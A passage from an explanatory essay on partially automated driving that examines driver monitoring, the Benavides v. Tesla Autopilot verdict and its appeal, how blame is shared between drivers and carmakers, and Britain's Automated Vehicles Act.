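Safety comparisons can also be misleading if they count different kinds of crashes. Airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes, so a carmaker that compared only its own crashes in which airbags deployed with all police-reported crashes would make its cars look more than five times as safe, even if they prevented no crashes.

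Driverless cars are easier to assess in one respect, because no human is supposed to take over and their crash rate reflects the car alone. George and colleagues note that early deployments have reduced certain types of crash. A fair comparison still has to use human drivers on the same streets, and it is little help in assessing a partly automated car, whose crash rate depends on both the machine and the person watching it.

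### Would a better system make strict monitoring unnecessary?

In principle, if a car misses few enough hazards, it matters little whether the driver is watching. Strict alerts would then annoy people for almost no benefit, and might lead them to go back to driving manually.

However, a low crash rate doesn't show that a car has reached that point, because drivers help keep the rate low. In the earlier invented example, the driver catches 98% of the hazards the original car misses. With nobody watching, that car would crash fifty times as often, so it would have to miss one-fiftieth as many hazards to keep the same crash rate. A maker that relaxes its alerts because the crash rate is low removes one of the causes of that low rate.

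A better argument would use the number of hazards the car misses, including those the driver catches. Makers could estimate this number by looking at the occasions when drivers brake or steer to avoid something and simulating what the car would have done otherwise. If the number were low enough, the maker could sell the system as Level 3 and allow the driver to look away, as General Motors plans to do from 2028. It would be hard to justify telling drivers they needn't watch closely while still requiring them to catch whatever the car misses.

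### Should carmakers withdraw partial automation?

Canellas and Haga make the strongest case for withdrawing partial automation, although they don't explicitly call for it. They consider it dangerous for NHTSA to allow cars that automate everything possible and leave the rest to the driver. If Cicchino is right that partial automation brings no extra safety, withdrawing it would deprive drivers of little besides comfort.

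But the same study found no clear increase in crashes either. A ban would prevent some crashes like the one in San Antonio but cause others among drivers who now get help staying in their lane, and nobody knows which number is larger.

Canellas and Haga's comparison with aviation also supports redesigning the automation rather than withdrawing it. In 1989 an American airline task force questioned the assumption that aircraft should always be automated as much as possible. The industry kept its automation and learned more about how pilots work with it, and flying became extremely safe. But pilots have far more training than drivers and usually more time to respond, so cars may need more restrictive designs to get the same result.

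Carmakers might keep most of the benefit with a narrower withdrawal, dropping continuous lane centring but still selling adaptive cruise control and emergency braking. In the first Volvo trial, drivers grew more distracted with the full system but not with adaptive cruise control alone. The NTSB is also uncertain whether adding automated lane keeping improves safety. The Volvo trial had only ten drivers, so the evidence justifies a larger study but not yet a ban.

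Replacing partially automated cars with driverless ones would remove the human supervisor who can get distracted. But driverless taxis that work only in parts of some cities can't replace a family car on a long highway trip. Companies also have to test driverless cars, and the Tempe crash showed that the professionals who supervise those tests can stop watching too.

### Are training and warnings enough?

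Carmakers already warn drivers extensively, and training is cheap compared with new sensors. Training might help people who rent an unfamiliar car or don't know which mode their own car is in.

There is little evidence from the crashes that better-informed drivers would have avoided them. The NTSB found that unfamiliarity with the system was not a factor in either Ford crash or in any Level 2 crash it had investigated earlier. It concluded that warnings against disengagement have limited effect and that designs that keep drivers engaged are a stronger approach. In Victor and colleagues' track tests, explicit instructions about the car's limits did not prevent crashes either.

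Experience can also undo training, because a driver may go for years without seeing a failure described in the manual. Ford should have printed the 65 mph cut-off in its manual, which would have cost almost nothing. But this would have helped the San Antonio driver only if the driver had remembered the cut-off while looking at a map at 74 mph.

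## How do courts and the public divide responsibility between driver and manufacturer?

A carmaker that leaves out a safeguard may have to pay for a resulting crash, even if the driver was mostly to blame. American juries have rarely decided how much, because lawsuits over Tesla crashes often end in dismissal or settlement (Fortune, 2025). The main exception is *Benavides v. Tesla*, in which a federal jury in Miami in August 2025 ordered Tesla to pay $243 million.

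### Design defects and shares of fault

In a design-defect case, the injured person doesn't have to show that any part broke. She has to show that the product was unreasonably dangerous as designed, and that the design was a cause of her injury. Florida courts use two tests for the first part:

- Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it as intended or in a way the maker could reasonably foresee.
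- Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and leaving that design out made the product not reasonably safe.

Foreseeable misuse counts under both tests, so the maker can still be liable if the driver misused the car. But the maker doesn't have to build the safest car possible, and Florida juries must judge a 2019 car by the technology of 2019.

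If the driver and the manufacturer were both at fault, the jury divides the fault between them in percentages, which is called comparative fault. The percentages depend partly on how badly the jury thinks each party behaved, so they don't measure causation. A defect and a distracted driver can each be necessary for a crash whether the jury assigns the manufacturer 5% of the fault or 95%. A share of 33% therefore doesn't mean that a better design would prevent a third of such crashes.

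### The Key Largo crash

Beth Bloom, the federal judge who presided over the Benavides case, set out its undisputed facts in a pre-trial ruling, *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on Autopilot along Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot's cruise control was limited to 45 mph on such roads, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph while the car continued to steer.

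The driver dropped his phone and reached to the floor for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two pedestrians. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

McGee told the emergency operator, "I dropped my phone. Oh my God." He accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or 11 seconds at his speed. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it neither sounded an alert nor braked. Autopilot switched off 1.65 seconds before the crash, about 150 feet away, and gave only a visual alert.

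In the three months McGee had owned the car, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattention, often less than ten minutes apart. He frequently pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. On his last trip he had already been locked out once, and one more chime would have locked him out again.

The driver's account supports both sides. He knew that the car was not self-driving and that stopping at signs was his job. But he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" and expected it to stop for a parked car.

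### What each side argued

Benavides's family and Angulo alleged three main defects in the car. Tesla's answers come from the motion that Tesla (2025) filed after the trial.

| Alleged defect | Plaintiffs' argument | Tesla's answer |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction to suitable roads | The manual said Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let McGee use it on Card Sound Road. Cadillac already restricted its system by map. | More than 70 models offered driver assistance in 2019. Only that Cadillac had a map restriction, and its system was hands-free. |
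| Weak monitoring | Tesla recorded McGee's lockouts but did little to restrict him. | Only four models used driver-facing cameras. McGee's hands were on the wheel for the last 20 seconds. |
| No warning or braking | The car had detected the obstacles in time. | Emergency braking in 2019 reacted only to the rear of a vehicle in the same lane. The detections came from software that gathered data and could not control the car. McGee was also pressing the accelerator. |

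Tesla's strongest defence is on braking. Its lawyers challenged the plaintiffs to name any 2019 car that would have stopped at that junction, and according to Tesla they never tried. Its defence on monitoring is much weaker. McGee was holding the wheel with one hand while he felt for his phone with the other, so the steering sensor registered a driver in control even though he was looking at the floor. The NTSB had criticised steering sensors for this reason in its Williston report, two years before the Key Largo crash.

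The plaintiffs also argued that Tesla's marketing had led drivers to trust the car too much. They cited the name "Autopilot" and claims by Elon Musk, including that Teslas on Autopilot were already safer than human drivers. There was no evidence that McGee had heard Musk's claims, and he said they had not affected his decision to buy the car. Bloom ruled that this was irrelevant to whether the danger was obvious, which depends on what a reasonable person would think. Tesla had argued that everyone knows it is dangerous to drive without watching the road. Bloom replied that the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, which a reasonable person might not find obvious.

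Causation was the plaintiffs' hardest problem. A map restriction or a longer lockout would have stopped McGee from using Autopilot, but he would still have had his phone. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that he might have reached for it anyway, and that other drivers run the same stop sign without Autopilot. One of them, Mary Cummings, thought the suspensions Tesla introduced in its 2023 recall would "probably" have kept him off Autopilot that day. McGee would probably have looked up sooner if he had been steering himself, because the car would have started to drift, but nobody could prove it. The plaintiffs only needed to show that a defect was more likely than not a substantial factor in the crash.

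Bloom left the design and warning claims to the jury. At that stage she had to read the evidence in the plaintiffs' favour, so she did not rule that Autopilot was defective. Fortune reports that she dismissed the claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation.

### The award

The jury found that a defect in the car and McGee's negligence were both legal causes of the harm, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. The jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. The defect that persuaded the jury is less clear. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points to road restriction and driver monitoring, whereas Hanson Bridgett emphasises the car's failure to brake.

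The jury valued the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, and Tesla owed only its own share of that:

0.33 × $129 million = $42.57 million

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was $42.57 million, which the news site CarComplaints divides into $19.47 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The share of the driver, McGee, would be $86.43 million, but the judgment doesn't order him to pay it because he was not a defendant and had already settled with the plaintiffs for an undisclosed sum.

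The jury then ordered Tesla alone to pay another $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant. This brought Tesla's total to $242.57 million, nearly twice the value of all the plaintiffs' losses, although the jury gave it only a third of the fault.

If McGee had been the one injured and had sued, he would have collected nothing in most states. According to Marquette University Law School, those states bar claims by people who were mostly to blame for their own injuries, as a driver with 67% of the fault would be. Tesla could thus pay $243 million when a bystander is hurt and nothing when the driver is, even if the defect and the split of fault are the same. Most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers.

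### The appeal

Tesla asked Judge Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla then appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit.

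On 9 July 2026 the attorneys general of those three states filed a brief supporting Tesla. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that they asked the court to throw out the judgment or, failing that, to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. Florida has a cap of that size, but whether the punitive award exceeds it depends on which compensatory figure is used. The award is far above three times Tesla's share ($127.7 million) but well below three times the full $129 million ($387 million).

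The table shows what Tesla would owe under the reductions that it or its supporters have requested.

| Outcome | Compensatory | Punitive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment stands | $42.6 million | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| Punitive damages limited to three times Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $127.7 million | $170.3 million |
| Punitive damages limited to the same amount as Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $42.6 million | $85.1 million |
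| No punitive damages | $42.6 million | None | $42.6 million |
| No punitive damages, and losses revalued at $69 million | $22.8 million | None | $22.8 million |

Tesla rejected a $60 million settlement offer before the trial, according to Electrek (2026). If the finding of liability stands, Tesla will end up paying less than that only if the court removes nearly all of the punitive damages.

Tesla's best argument for removing the punitive damages rests on a state case about the Delray Beach crash, which happened less than two months before the one in Key Largo. In February 2025, a state appeals court refused to let the driver's estate claim punitive damages because the estate had not shown the required level of negligence (Florida District Courts of Appeal, 2025). Tesla says the evidence in the two cases was materially identical and that a federal court applying Florida law must reach the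 same result. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) adds that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment, and stresses that the jury held the driver primarily responsible.

The plaintiffs also presented evidence that had little to do with Autopilot's design, accusing Tesla of hiding data from the car. Tesla says that Bloom had rejected the claim of bad faith before the trial and that hearing about the data prejudiced the jury. But Electrek reports that in October 2025 she sanctioned Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations. Tesla had told the plaintiffs that certain crash data did not exist, and an outside researcher then recovered it.

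The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports Tesla, lists the appeal as pending, and the court appears not to have ruled by early December 2026.

### Trials Tesla won and a case it settled

Tesla won its earlier Autopilot trials. In April 2023 a Los Angeles jury cleared it over a crash that injured a driver. The first trial over a death followed later that year in Riverside County, California. The driver had been drinking, and the jury cleared Tesla by nine votes to three after days of deliberation. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment* slightly overstates the result when it says the jury "had no trouble" clearing Tesla. The Riverside jury decided only whether the car had a manufacturing defect, so its verdict doesn't contradict the finding in Miami that the design was defective.

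In September 2026, Tesla settled another case shortly before trial (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*). According to the Chinese news report *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (凤凰网, 2026), Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez was driving a 2014 Model S on Autopilot on Interstate 680 in California at about 4 a.m. on 18 February 2023 when it hit a fire truck parked across the road. The car was travelling at about 70 mph, and the crash killed him and seriously injured his brother Caleb.

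The Mendozas' lawyers relied heavily on Tesla's marketing. In May 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed their claim that Tesla had concealed information, but he let their claim of fraudulent misrepresentation proceed and called the name "Autopilot" misleading. According to the Chinese report, this ruling led Tesla to settle. It may have, but the terms are confidential, and companies also settle cases they expect to win, since trials are expensive and juries unpredictable.

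### Criminal charges against drivers

Prosecutors have charged drivers after several crashes. The operator in the Tempe crash pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors had decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. In Gardena, California, a Tesla on Autopilot left a freeway in December 2019, ran a red light and killed two people in another car. Its driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter and received probation. The drivers in the Philadelphia and Katy crashes face homicide charges.

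No carmaker appears to have been convicted over a crash of this kind, but carmakers may still share responsibility. A criminal court decides whether the accused committed an offence and doesn't divide fault, so a driver can be guilty even if a bad design also contributed. Prosecutors also find it much easier to prove that one driver was streaming a television show than that someone in a large company was criminally reckless. A driver's conviction therefore leaves the manufacturer's share of the fault for a civil court to decide.

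### Whom do people blame?

Jurors bring their own intuitions about machines to court. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) tested these intuitions with hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a primary driver, who did the driving, and a secondary driver, who could step in. Either could be a human or a machine. In a Level 2 car, the machine is the primary driver and the human is the secondary one.

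In some stories, only one driver made a mistake, by wrongly taking over from a primary driver who was driving correctly. Participants blamed the driver who took over more, whether it was the human or the machine. In other stories, the primary driver made a mistake and the other driver failed to correct it. When both had erred in this way, participants blamed the human more, even if the machine was the primary driver.

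Awad and colleagues concluded that the public will underreact to faults in automated cars, and that juries may therefore regulate the cars badly. The Miami verdict supports this only in part. The jury assigned the driver twice as much fault as the manufacturer, but it also punished the manufacturer severely. Unlike participants in an experiment, who read a short story, jurors hear days of evidence about what a company knew and could have done differently.

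A later paper, *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021), seems to point the other way. It compared a car driving itself with a human driving an ordinary car. People blamed the automated car more, even in situations that were harder for it. But each story had only one driver, either the car or the human. Both results could be true if people hold machines to a high standard but shift the blame to a human who was supposed to be watching.

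In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. When the system fails, the operator absorbs the moral and legal blame despite having had only limited control, and this protects the technology and its makers.

The idea applies only to people with limited control, so it doesn't fit every driver who takes the blame. McGee had his foot on the accelerator and a clear view of the junction for 11 seconds. The term better describes the drivers in Victor and colleagues' track tests who crashed with their eyes on the road. The Tempe operator falls in between. She chose to stream a show, but Uber had put her alone in a job that people do badly and then barely supervised her.

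### The case for blaming the driver

The driver, McGee, had agreed to supervise Autosteer. To use it, he first had to enable it on a screen that told him to do so only if he would pay close attention. Each time he switched it on, the car reminded him to keep his hands on the wheel. He was also the last person who could have prevented the crash, and even the plaintiffs' side accepted that he was better placed than Tesla to do so in the final five seconds.

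Consent is a strong defense when a driver sues over his own injuries, but a weak one against Benavides's family, because she had not agreed to anything.

Holding drivers responsible should also deter them from picking up their phones. But a driver who looks away at 62 mph already risks death and prison, so a larger share of civil damages may not deter him much more, especially if his insurer pays. Deterrence also works only on choices, and some inattention in these cars is a gradual lapse that the driver doesn't notice.

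The most serious argument is that large verdicts discourage innovation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which three other business groups joined, warns that they act as an "innovation tax". By its account, the jury held that because Tesla had added one new technology, it should have added several more. The brief argues that carmakers will hold back features that would have saved lives, because a company that adds no new technology avoids that risk. It adds that the features Tesla left out have drawbacks too, such as making cars brake for hazards that aren't there. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make such systems died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor could file it again.

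This argument is convincing for emergency braking, if no car at the time could have done what the plaintiffs wanted. It is less convincing for the other two alleged defects, because map restrictions and driver-facing cameras were already on sale. The argument also depends on the claim that Autopilot made driving safer, which independent researchers have not shown.

Tesla and the Chamber also point out that most other carmakers left out the same safeguards. Courts have long been wary of this defence. In a well-known American case from 1932, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm. Working radios would have brought them a weather warning, but neither tug had one. Few other tugs had radios either, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. Florida's rules are more favourable to manufacturers, since juries there must consider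 the state of the art, but it is hard to argue that a device a competitor already sells is beyond the state of the art.

### The case for blaming the manufacturer

Tesla could foresee this kind of misuse because the NTSB had asked it in 2017 to restrict Autopilot to suitable roads and monitor drivers better. It could also foresee misuse by McGee himself because its own system had recorded 23 lockouts, and few manufacturers have such a detailed record of a customer misusing their product before someone gets hurt.

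The manufacturer also has far more control over future crashes. A driver who learns from a crash makes one car safer, whereas Tesla can change two million cars with a software update. Legal scholars often argue that the law should put the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. For a single crash, that is usually the driver, who only had to watch the road, but for a pattern of crashes it is more likely to be the company.

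Splitting the damages can weaken the manufacturer's incentive to make such a change. Suppose, using invented figures, that an update would cost $60 million and prevent crashes that do $129 million of harm, so it is worth making. If juries would assign the company 33% of the fault for those crashes, the company would save only $42.6 million in damages and would lose money on the update. Punitive damages can make up the shortfall, but only roughly, because juries don't set them by calculating it.

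If manufacturers paid all of the damages, drivers who drink or speed would no longer pay for their part in a crash. A divided verdict keeps some pressure on both drivers and manufacturers, and the evidence in Benavides seems to justify assigning each a substantial share. The exact split of 67 to 33 is much harder to defend, and another jury could reasonably have reversed it.

### British law on cars that drive themselves

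Britain has tried to settle part of this question in advance through the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which lets the government authorise a car as self-driving if it can drive safely and legally without anyone watching it. The safety standard is that of a careful and competent human driver. Every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company responsible for how the car drives. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

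The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge". While the car is driving itself, she cannot be prosecuted for offences such as speeding or dangerous driving. If the car asks her to take over, she must do so within a set period, after which she is responsible for the driving again. She remains responsible for matters such as insurance throughout.

Under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the car's insurer pays victims first, and they don't have to prove that the car was defective. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer. In a case like Benavides, the family would not have had to spend four years in court before a jury decided whether the company owed them anything.

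The 2024 Act also makes it a crime for the company to withhold safety information from the regulator or give it false information. Another offence covers marketing that could mislead people into thinking a car can drive itself when the government hasn't authorised it to.

This immunity does not cover Level 2 drivers. The Act counts a car as driving itself only if nobody is monitoring it in order to step in immediately, and a Level 2 driver has to do that monitoring. Britain approved Ford's BlueCruise for hands-free use on motorways in 2023. A British driver who did what the San Antonio driver did could therefore be prosecuted as if she had been steering, and anyone who wanted Ford to share the blame would still have to prove that its design was defective.
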